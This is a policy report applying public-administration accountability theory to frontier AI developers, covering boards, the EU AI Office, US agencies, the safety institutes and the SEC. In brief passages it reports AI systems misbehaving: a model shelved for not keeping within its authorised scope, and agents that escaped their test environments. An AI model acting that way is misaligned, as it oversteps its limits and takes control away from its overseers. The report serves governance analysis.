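# To whom frontier AI developers answer: bureaucratic, legal, professional and political accountability

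## What an accountability forum is and how to recognise one

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few companies attempt this training because it requires so much computing power and staff. The models are unusually versatile, and a single one can draft a contract, write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developers are not public bodies, and voters did not choose their managers. Much of what the companies know about their own models stays inside unless they publish it or someone with the power to do so makes them hand it over.

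A developer makes a catastrophic-risk claim when it states how likely its system is to cause or enable mass harm, or states that its safeguards are sufficient. An example is "This model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon." Many such claims appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders have trouble checking these claims because the developer usually ran most of the tests itself, the harm has not happened, and a developer that uses a word like "sufficient" is judging how much danger other people should accept.

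Public administration, the academic study of how government bodies work and who keeps them in check, has a developed vocabulary for describing who must answer to whom. Scholars worked it out for ministries and agencies, so it needs some adjusting before it fits an AI company making such a claim.

### The definition and the seven-element test

The word "accountability" began with bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Bovens follows the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in tracing the idea to 1085, when William I of England made the property holders in his realm count what they owned for the Domesday Books. William's subjects had to account to him, but in modern usage the authorities account to citizens.

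*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens 2010) separates two uses of the word that people often confuse. In the first, accountability is a virtue, and calling an official or a firm "accountable" praises it as open, fair and responsible. Dubnick found the word in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, though most of those bills hardly used it again. People disagree about what the virtue consists of. Herman Finer held in 1936 that a civil servant's first duty is subservience to the government of the day, while Carl Friedrich answered in 1940 that responsiveness to what people commonly need and want was the better standard. In the second use, accountability is a mechanism, an arrangement under which one party can make another answer to it. Whether a company is subject to such an arrangement is a question of fact, and we can answer it without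 first deciding whether the company is a good one.

For the mechanism, Bovens's 2007 definition is the usual starting point. An actor owes a forum an explanation and justification of its conduct; the forum can question the actor and judge it; and the actor may face consequences. He breaks this into seven elements, all of which must be present:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum.
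2. The actor is under an obligation.
3. The obligation is to explain and justify, which takes more than reporting.
4. What the actor explains is its own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Most of these are broader than they appear. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The obligation may come from law, but Bovens also accepts informal and self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit. Consequences can include fines, criminal penalties, a veto over what the actor wants to do, a ruined career or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can expose waste and recommend a remedy but cannot enforce one, so they leave it to parliament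 to put pressure on the minister.

Scholars disagree about the seventh element. Bovens (2005) required only that an actor feel obliged to explain and justify what it did, and did not mention consequences. Dubnick and Frederickson (2011), in *Public Accountability*, require even less, only a social relationship in which at least one party perceives an expectation of account-giving. Their example is two strangers who reach a four-way stop at the same moment, each assuming that the other will answer for his or her driving. By 2007 Bovens had adopted the stricter view that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He wrote "consequences" because "sanction" would exclude ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints and often obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and because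 forums sometimes reward. Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, objects that "sanction" in proper English does not mean only punishment, and that the talk of actors and forums gives an old idea a new name. Yet he too lists a right to sanction among the attributes of accountability, so the disagreement is mostly about words. Romzek (2015), in *Living Accountability*, takes the milder position that accountability is answerability for performance, which ought to end in a reward or a sanction if it is working. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and holds that without sanction there is no accountability. For catastrophic-risk claims the strict reading is safer, because a developer can explain itself at length to many people and lose nothing by it. It is still useful to note answerability and consequences separately, since a forum may have one without the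 other.

The seven-element test establishes only whether an accountability relationship exists. How well it works is a matter of degree, and Bovens offers three standards for judging it. The democratic standard is whether elected bodies can monitor and change what the actor does, the constitutional standard is whether the arrangement restrains abuse of power, and the learning standard is whether it makes the organisation better at its job. A relationship can have all seven elements and still do badly on all three standards.

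### What does not count as accountability

Transparency is what people most often mistake for accountability. Bovens calls it a prerequisite, since a forum needs information, but publishing information does not by itself ensure that anyone will scrutinise the publisher. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models, found the same confusion in the AI literature and describes transparency alone as "publication without consequence". It also distinguishes accountability from explainability and liability, which the older literature on government had less reason to worry about. Explainability is the ability to say how a system produced its output, which doesn't involve judging anyone. Liability means that someone pays, which can happen without anyone establishing what went wrong.

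Participation comes before a decision, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. When an agency consults interested groups, they contribute to its decision but do not judge it, and the agency faces no consequences if its reasons fail to convince them. A developer that surveys its users about how a model ought to behave is consulting them in this sense. Bovens concedes that the line between participation and accountability is thin in practice, because an actor that expects awkward questions will often change course before anyone asks them.

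Accountability is the part of control that works through explanation and judgement. Control is broader and includes every way of directing what somebody does, such as orders, subsidies and laws, many of which work without anyone having to explain anything. For example, a government that restricts the sale of advanced chips constrains what a developer can train without questioning the developer.

### Sorting the forums

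*Accountability in the Public Sector* (Romzek and Dubnick, 1987), a study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, named four types of accountability that public agencies use to manage what others expect of them: bureaucratic, legal, professional and political. The types differ in whether control over the agency comes from inside or outside, and in whether the degree of control is high or low. In *Accountability*, a set of lecture notes for a public administration course, Imperial adds the relationship typical of each type. Imperial cites a 1994 paper by Romzek and Dubnick, but all four names already appear in the 1987 study.

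| | Control from inside the agency | Control from outside the agency |
|---|---|---|
| **High degree of control** | Bureaucratic: superior and subordinate | Legal: principal and agent |
| **Low degree of control** | Professional: layperson and expert | Political: constituent and representative |

In bureaucratic accountability, people at the top set priorities and supervise closely, and subordinates follow orders and standard procedures. In legal accountability, an outsider can impose formal sanctions or enforce a contract. This outsider is typically whoever makes the laws that the agency has to carry out. In professional accountability, managers lack the knowledge to direct their experts, so they defer to them on how to do the work and hold them responsible for the result. In political accountability, the agency tries to respond to its constituents, who may be the general public or the elected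 officials who appointed its head. One difficulty for the agency is knowing which of them it represents.

When Lindberg reviewed the literature a quarter of a century later, he counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of "accountability". His scheme for ordering them kept both earlier distinctions, the source of control and the strength of control, and added the direction of the relationship. He also warned that a finding about one subtype may not hold for another. Evidence that elections discipline politicians, for instance, is little help in judging whether inspections discipline firms.

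Bovens uses a simpler criterion, who sits in the forum, and identifies at least five types. Political accountability is owed to elected representatives, parties and voters, with the media as an informal forum of growing power. Voters delegate authority to a parliament, parliament to ministers and ministers to officials, and each delegate answers to whoever gave it authority. Legal accountability is owed to courts. Bovens considers this the least ambiguous type, because judges apply detailed standards from statute or precedent. Administrative accountability is owed to auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and independent supervisory authorities, who carry out regular checks, often under a specific statute. Professional accountability is owed to peers, organised in associations and disciplinary tribunals that enforce a binding code. Social accountability is owed to interest groups, charities, clients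 and the public at large. Bovens has doubts about this category, because these groups often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences, and sometimes there is no clearly defined body to report to.

### Fitting the types to a company

Both schemes assume that the accountable body is a public agency, so some of their labels are harder to apply when it is a company, especially the labels for regulators. In Romzek and Dubnick's grid, "bureaucratic" means control by superiors inside the agency. A regulator that inspects a developer's safety records works from outside and can impose formal sanctions, so the grid classes it as legal, along with the courts. Bovens calls the same regulator "administrative" and reserves "legal" for courts.

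This report classifies regulators and courts separately because they work differently. A regulator can generally open an inquiry when it likes, hire technical staff and return with more questions, whereas a court generally waits until someone entitled to sue brings a case, and then decides that case. A regulator sets rules, reads reports and inspects, so its daily work is more like a demanding superior's than a court's. From here on, company boards and regulators therefore both count as bureaucratic forums, and only courts count as legal ones. The drawback is that "bureaucratic" now covers forums both inside and outside the company, although Romzek and Dubnick treated that distinction as fundamental. A board chooses the chief executive and shares the company's interest in its success, and a regulator should do neither.

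External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices, also fit the two axes poorly. They are professional forums because they judge by the standards of their field, and "professional" here covers anyone who does so, whether or not the developer employs them. But they are outside the developer and have little control over it, so a strict reading of the axes would wrongly group engineers examining test results with voters, as political forums.

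Political accountability survives the move from agency to company but needs a new foundation. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated power to the minister. Nobody delegated anything to an AI developer except its owners and investors. A legislature that summons a chief executive is therefore not a principal calling in its agent. This does not disqualify it, since Bovens points out that courts and professional associations are not principals either. The legislature's claim to an answer has to rest on something else, chiefly that it represents people whom the technology might harm. The word for this is standing, a forum's recognised right to judge on behalf of the people at risk. (Legal standing is narrower. It is the right to bring a particular case before a court.)

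Social accountability is not a separate type in this report because advocacy groups, customers and journalists, though they matter a good deal to developers, do so mostly by prompting action elsewhere, such as a hearing or a lawsuit. Kun's examples of AI forums fit the four remaining types fairly well. A manager who reviews the work of AI developers is a bureaucratic forum, as is a regulator who audits the company. Citizens who vote on politicians' AI policies are a political forum. Stakeholder groups that commission audits and publicise the results gain the authority of a professional forum from their auditors, as long as those auditors are competent.

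### Many eyes and many hands

Romzek recalls that she became interested in accountability when she heard about a city administrator who received an award at a luncheon from the regional chapter of a professional association. At its meeting that evening, the city commission fired the administrator. Neither body had necessarily made a mistake, because they expected different things from someone in that job.

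An organisation faces several forums at once, which ask for different information and apply different criteria, so they may well reach different verdicts on the same conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. When a developer releases a model, a regulator would ask whether the company followed the rules, while a court would ask whether it breached a duty to the person suing. Evaluators might ask whether the tests support the developer's conclusion, and legislators whether the public will accept the release. The developer can truthfully say that it satisfied one forum while failing the rest. It can also try to shape what the forums expect. Romzek describes accountability as a two-way street and gives the example of General Norman Schwarzkopf, who prepared the American public for heavy casualties before the first Iraq war and looked like a master tactician when they did not occur.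 A company that writes its own risk thresholds has an even better opportunity to shape the expectations it is judged against.

A forum faces the problem of many hands, because an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Decisions pass through many people, some leave before the effects show, and newcomers carry on practices whose reasons they never learned. Bovens calls the result "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A claim about catastrophic risk can be produced in this way. One team designs the tests, another runs them, somebody condenses the results for the system card, and an executive approves the release. Parties outside the company can be involved too. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider of a model from the integrators who build products on it, the deployers who put those products to use and the overseers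 who are supposed to monitor them. The model itself is not a candidate for the party that answers to the forum. Even Kun, whose title asks whether AI can be accountable, has a responsible party answer the forum's questions about it.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to choose whom to call.

Corporate accountability treats the organisation as a single actor. Courts and regulators favour it because they don't have to work out who did what. It applies more readily to companies than to governments, because most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, while most European countries give public bodies immunity from prosecution.

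Under hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers for everyone in the organisation and then deals with subordinates internally. Legislatures tend to hold organisations to account this way. A chief executive who testifies about a safety test takes responsibility for it but may know very little about how it was done.

Collective accountability lets the forum pick any member of an organisation and hold that person responsible for what the organisation did. Bovens finds this hard to defend morally. In the fraud cases at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, a forum could have held a statistician who only processed data as responsible as the director who ordered the secret accounts. He accepts it for small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet, and a company's board of directors might qualify for the same reason.

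Individual accountability holds each person responsible for their own contribution. It is the fairest approach but takes the most work, and it is characteristic of the professions. When a medical error comes before a disciplinary tribunal, for example, the tribunal tries to establish how far the individual doctor fell short of professional standards. AI researchers generally do not need a licence to practise, so a tribunal would usually have no licence to revoke.

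### Three relationships put to the test

A system card that a developer posts on its website is, by itself, transparency rather than accountability, because it has no forum. The developer is the actor, and the card covers its conduct, including the tests it ran, what it found and why it went ahead. A careful card also argues that the safeguards are adequate, which goes some way towards justification. But the card is addressed to no one in particular, and the company may ignore any reader's questions. Readers can publish their opinions, and bad publicity would count as a consequence on Bovens's definition, but none of these readers has the task of reaching a verdict. A company that publishes voluntarily is also under no obligation, so it can publish less next time. If a statute requires the card, the developer owes it to the authority that enforces the statute, and that relationship needs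 a separate test.

Bovens mentions an apparent counterexample in which school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports on individual schools online. Although there was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. So publication can produce some of the pressure that a forum would. Unlike an inspector's report, though, a system card is written by the developer itself.

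Suppose that a regulator sends the developer a binding request for information, as the European Commission may under the EU's AI Act. The actor, forum and obligation are clear, and the request itself counts as a question. The third element, justification, is met if the regulator asks why the company judged its safeguards sufficient, but not if it asks only for test logs. The regulator also needs the authority to reach a finding. The developer may face consequences for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer, and for what a truthful answer reveals. Kun reports that Lindberg counts only penalties for failing to answer as part of accountability. A regulator with only the power to impose those penalties could get a truthful, alarming answer and have no means of acting on it. A regulator that can impose both kinds of consequence passes the test on all seven elements.

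A body can pass the test and still be a poor judge of the claim. The test does not cover competence, so a regulator can pass without employing anyone who understands the answer. The regulator also depends on the company for most of the details, and Kun treats this imbalance of information as one of the main obstacles to accountability in AI. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers keep changing a model's weights, safety layers and instructions after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

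An invited evaluation is the hardest of the three to classify. A developer asks an external evaluator to examine a model before release, under an agreement that lets the evaluator publish its findings but not stop the release. The early timing does not disqualify it, since Bovens allows for ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and cites the Danish committee on European affairs as a very active one. He also allows for self-imposed obligations, and this one may be enforceable as a contract once the developer has signed. But the developer chose the evaluator and can choose a different one next time.

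An evaluator with access only to the model is testing a product. It becomes a forum for the developer's conduct only if staff have to answer its questions, explaining how they built the safeguards and justifying their trust in them. The evaluator can publish a judgement, but the consequences are indirect. A critical report may embarrass the developer, worry its customers or prompt a regulator to act. Bovens calls similar arrangements in government diagonal accountability, where an audit office cannot compel anyone but reports to a minister or parliament that can. The evaluator's position is somewhat weaker, because parliament expects the audit office's report, while nobody in particular may be expecting the evaluator's.

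On balance, the invited evaluation narrowly qualifies as an accountability forum, as long as the developer's staff must answer questions and the evaluators can actually publish their findings. If the developer can edit or withhold the report, the arrangement becomes consultancy, in which the company receives advice and outsiders can't tell whether it followed it.

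## Bureaucratic accountability: company boards and regulators

Bureaucratic accountability starts inside the company, where somebody has the authority to stop a training run or hold back a release. To judge how effective that authority is, we need to know who holds it, whom that person reports to and whether anyone has used it.

### Who can stop a release inside the company

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and advises whether its safeguards are good enough. Senior management can accept or reject this advice. On paper, though, the managers who want to release a product do not have the final say on whether it is safe, because they answer to the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI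 announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied, and in 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company confirmed that the committee could halt one.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee uses this power to win changes quietly or simply approves everything. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an opinion article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, notes that the committee's decisions are not public. The article also criticizes the committee for not preventing OpenAI from adding mental health features to its chatbot, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. That example concerns privacy and medical risk rather than mass harm.

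OpenAI has stopped work on safety grounds. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The following month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope. These decisions are evidence that somebody at OpenAI can halt work, but they are weaker evidence of accountability, because a manager can pause work without any superior demanding it.

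The OpenAI board overruled its chief executive once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him left the board. The episode shows that a board's legal authority over a chief executive may have little effect if the staff and the main investor side with the chief executive. Because the dispute was not over a particular release, it doesn't show that a board would fail to stop one.

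Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to approve a model and had to inform the board. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trustees have the right to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, but they do not approve individual models.

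For several years, Anthropic's policy included a pledge not to train or deploy models unless adequate safety measures were in place. Just Security reports that the company largely removed that pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had named Kaplan its responsible scaling officer in 2024, so the officer who was supposed to hold the company to its rule was also one of the executives who defended removing it. Employees can still ask whether Anthropic is following its policy, but the policy now gives them weaker grounds to argue for a pause.

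The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Anthropic has nevertheless paused since: on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining a new model, to improve its safeguards. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.) He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it could grow longer. As with OpenAI's pauses, the announcement is no evidence that anyone above management forced the decision.

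Google DeepMind has a longer line of authority because it is a subsidiary of Alphabet. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who reports to the board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes through a special class of shares, so the board answers largely to them. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review models that approach dangerous capability levels, but there is no well-known case of one of them stopping a release.

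Unlike any outside forum, a board can call in any employee and act the same afternoon. But directors also want the company to succeed, and all three developers wrote the rules their boards judge them by. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A board can therefore find that management followed the rules without deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable to anyone outside the company.

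### The EU AI Office

Among outside bodies, the EU AI Office has the widest powers over frontier models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission supervises general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its powers over their developers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026).

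*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The office can first request documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it then finds a breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk (the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm), it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer can offer commitments during this process, and the Commission can make them binding instead of pursuing the case.

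The European Commission's power to evaluate models gives it far more access than outside testers usually get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took shape only weeks before enforcement began, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask for access to the computers that host the model, and for any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It may make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This matters because a developer that can see the test questions could adjust the model to pass them.

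The same regulation requires the Commission to consider, before appointing an outside expert to test a model, whether the expert had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but awkward, since many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the developers. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found an infringement at first sight and a risk of serious damage.

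Article 101 of the Act caps the fine for refusing to answer a request at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The same ceiling applies to a misleading answer, a denial of access and a breach of the developer's other duties. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the correct ceiling for a refused request, but Christoph gives 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

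The office used the first of its powers within a month. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety. She also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests. A separate set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to a larger group.

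The safety questions had three subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account of them:

- **Security:** how developers protect their models, including against theft by people or by AI.
- **External evaluation:** how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the safety advice they receive.
- **Monitoring:** how developers watch the use of a model once the public has it.

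These go further than a request for test results, because a developer that must describe how it handled an evaluator's advice will have to explain why it rejected any of it. The office also sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluation, which gave them some idea of the standard it would apply.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that ignores one faces a fine only after receiving another. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the AI Office was analysing the companies' answers. By then the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step. The office has not yet published a judgement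 on the answers.

How soon the AI Office can act depends partly on staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes a reply from Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, which said that more than 40 of the office's over 140 staff work in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. On either count, the unit has about four people for each company that received the safety questions, and those people have other work too. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

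The Commission also has to decide how strictly to enforce the AI Act. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use its powers early. The United States is pressing it to hold back. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A regulator's technical staff can do little about such pressure, which may well affect whether a finding leads to a penalty.

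### Federal and state agencies in the United States

No American agency has powers like these over frontier models. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei called on Congress to give the government the authority to halt the development of models too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times. The United States does have a consumer-protection agency with broad powers to investigate, and a few state offices that developers must send reports to.

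The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. The agency can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and ask a court to enforce its demands. It has no special authority to test a model before release, though it can hire experts to examine what it obtains. FTC investigations are generally confidential while under way, so outsiders know little about what it has asked.

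The FTC would consider whether a developer's claim about catastrophic risk misled people. Under its long-standing approach to advertising, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer told customers that its safeguards reliably stopped a model from helping to build weapons, the FTC could ask for the tests behind that statement. It would also have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. If a developer openly announced a one in ten chance of catastrophe, the law on deception would give the FTC no grounds to stop it. The ban on unfair practices might reach further, because it covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, but a case based on harm that has not yet happened would be difficult.

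The FTC's penalties also suit consumer protection better than public safety. For a first offence, it usually has to obtain an order governing the company's future conduct, and it can seek fines if the company breaks it. Such orders can be severe. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete algorithms it had developed with customers' photographs. The FTC has a small Office of Technology, but most of the agency's staff are lawyers and economists.

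California comes closer to regulating catastrophic risk itself. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is an unusual duty because it covers models the public may never see.

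The Office of Emergency Services mostly receives information. It was set up to coordinate responses to events such as earthquakes and wildfires, and the Act gives it no power to test a model or stop a release. The Act also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For instance, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a serious near miss may not count. The state's attorney general handles penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The Act does, however, address developers' claims about catastrophic risk more directly than most laws do. It forbids materially false or misleading statements, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

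New York will add a second office in January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to this office, which will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, which, like AI developers, know far more about their own risks than their supervisors do. But it will have to learn about AI models.

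### Institutes that test but cannot compel

Two government bodies have technical expertise but no authority over developers. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when it began to focus more on crime and national security. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, at least twice as many people as work in the AI Office's safety unit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a smaller team inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. It also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing.

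Neither body can require a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on agreements. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and expanded its institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind at the end of that year. The agreements commit the companies to cooperate but do not let the institutes veto a release, and a developer that withdrew would be embarrassed but not fined.

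The institutes' work can still change what a developer does. OpenAI (2025) reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to fix flaws like these, which are bad for business and easy to remedy. If a finding warranted a six-month delay, the developer would have much more reason to resist, and the institutes could only publish the finding, if the agreement allowed, or tell ministers.

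The AI Office was in much the same position until August. In May, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered access to a model but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported. European officials' ability to examine a model therefore depended on which company had built it. Pisonero Hernández quotes Virkkunen's promise that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the powers applied. The British and American institutes have gained no such powers.

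Under the seven-element test, the two institutes are more like an invited external evaluator than a regulator, because the developer's obligation to answer comes from its own agreement. Being part of government gives them direct access to ministers and to classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators generally lack, but it does not make them the developer's superior.

### What a securities regulator can ask Anthropic

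The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became one of Anthropic's regulators in mid-November 2026, when the company sold shares to the public in what The Business Times calls the biggest initial offering in history. The SEC oversees the information that listed companies give to investors. A company must publish a prospectus before it lists and regular reports afterwards, and these must describe the main risks to the business. SEC staff can send written questions about the filings. If Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were adequate, the staff could ask what supported the statement, and the correspondence would normally become public after the review.

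Between regular reports, a listed company must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a model's weights would very likely be material. If the SEC suspects that a company has misled investors, it can compel documents and testimony, go to court for fines, and seek to bar executives from running listed companies. Investors can also sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so lawyers will have checked its claims more carefully than those in a blog post.

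All of this depends on materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Supreme Court has told judges to assess an uncertain event by weighing its probability against its magnitude for the company. Harm to other people is material only as far as it affects the company's value, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

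Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one in a thousand risk each year of an accident that would bankrupt it and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected loss to its shareholders is $500 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the value of their shares. The expected loss to everyone else is $50 billion a year, a hundred times as much. Because the law limits shareholders' losses to the value of their shares, an investor could reasonably treat the risk as minor even if the public would find it intolerable.

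The SEC also cannot forbid a company to take a risk that it has properly disclosed. A developer could warn in its prospectus that its products might contribute to a catastrophe, and the warning would protect it from a claim that it had hidden the danger. If SEC staff questioned Anthropic about its six-week delay, they might ask whether the company had told investors that safety work could hold up new products, but they would have no authority to ask for a longer delay.

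The bodies compare as follows.

| Body | What it may demand | May it test or inspect? | What it can impose | Technical staff | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | Documents, information, access to models | Yes, with up to the access that the developer's employees have | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of a model in the EU | About 36 to 40 in the safety unit, not all technical | Sent safety questions to about ten developers |
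| **US Federal Trade Commission** | Documents, written answers, testimony | No special power over models | Orders on conduct; fines mainly for breaking them | Small Office of Technology | Opened an industry-wide investigation |
| **California Office of Emergency Services** | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | No | Nothing itself; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Mainly an emergency-management agency | Reporting duties began in January 2026 |
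| **New York's new AI office** | Incident reports and safety documents | No | Nothing by way of blocking a release; the attorney general can seek fines | Still to be built up | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Nothing | Yes, by agreement | Nothing | More than 100 | Tests models before release |
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | Nothing | Yes, by agreement | Nothing | Small specialist team | Found flaws that OpenAI then fixed |
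| **US Securities and Exchange Commission** | Filings; documents and testimony in an investigation | No | Fines, orders; can seek bars on executives | Mostly lawyers and accountants | Oversaw Anthropic's listing documents |

### Do regulators know only what developers tell them?

A sceptic could say the differences in the table matter less than they seem to, because all these bodies start from what the developer chooses to declare. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 made a similar complaint. As Uuk (2026) summarises it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify such things as evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, support the Act and want the Commission to use all of its powers,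 from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office's experience so far supports the complaint, though developers may leave incidents out of their declarations because they haven't noticed them rather than to conceal them. Commission officials said in the summer that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the first escaped-agent incidents before the public heard of them, according to Euronext. But Virkkunen told reporters in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO, she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

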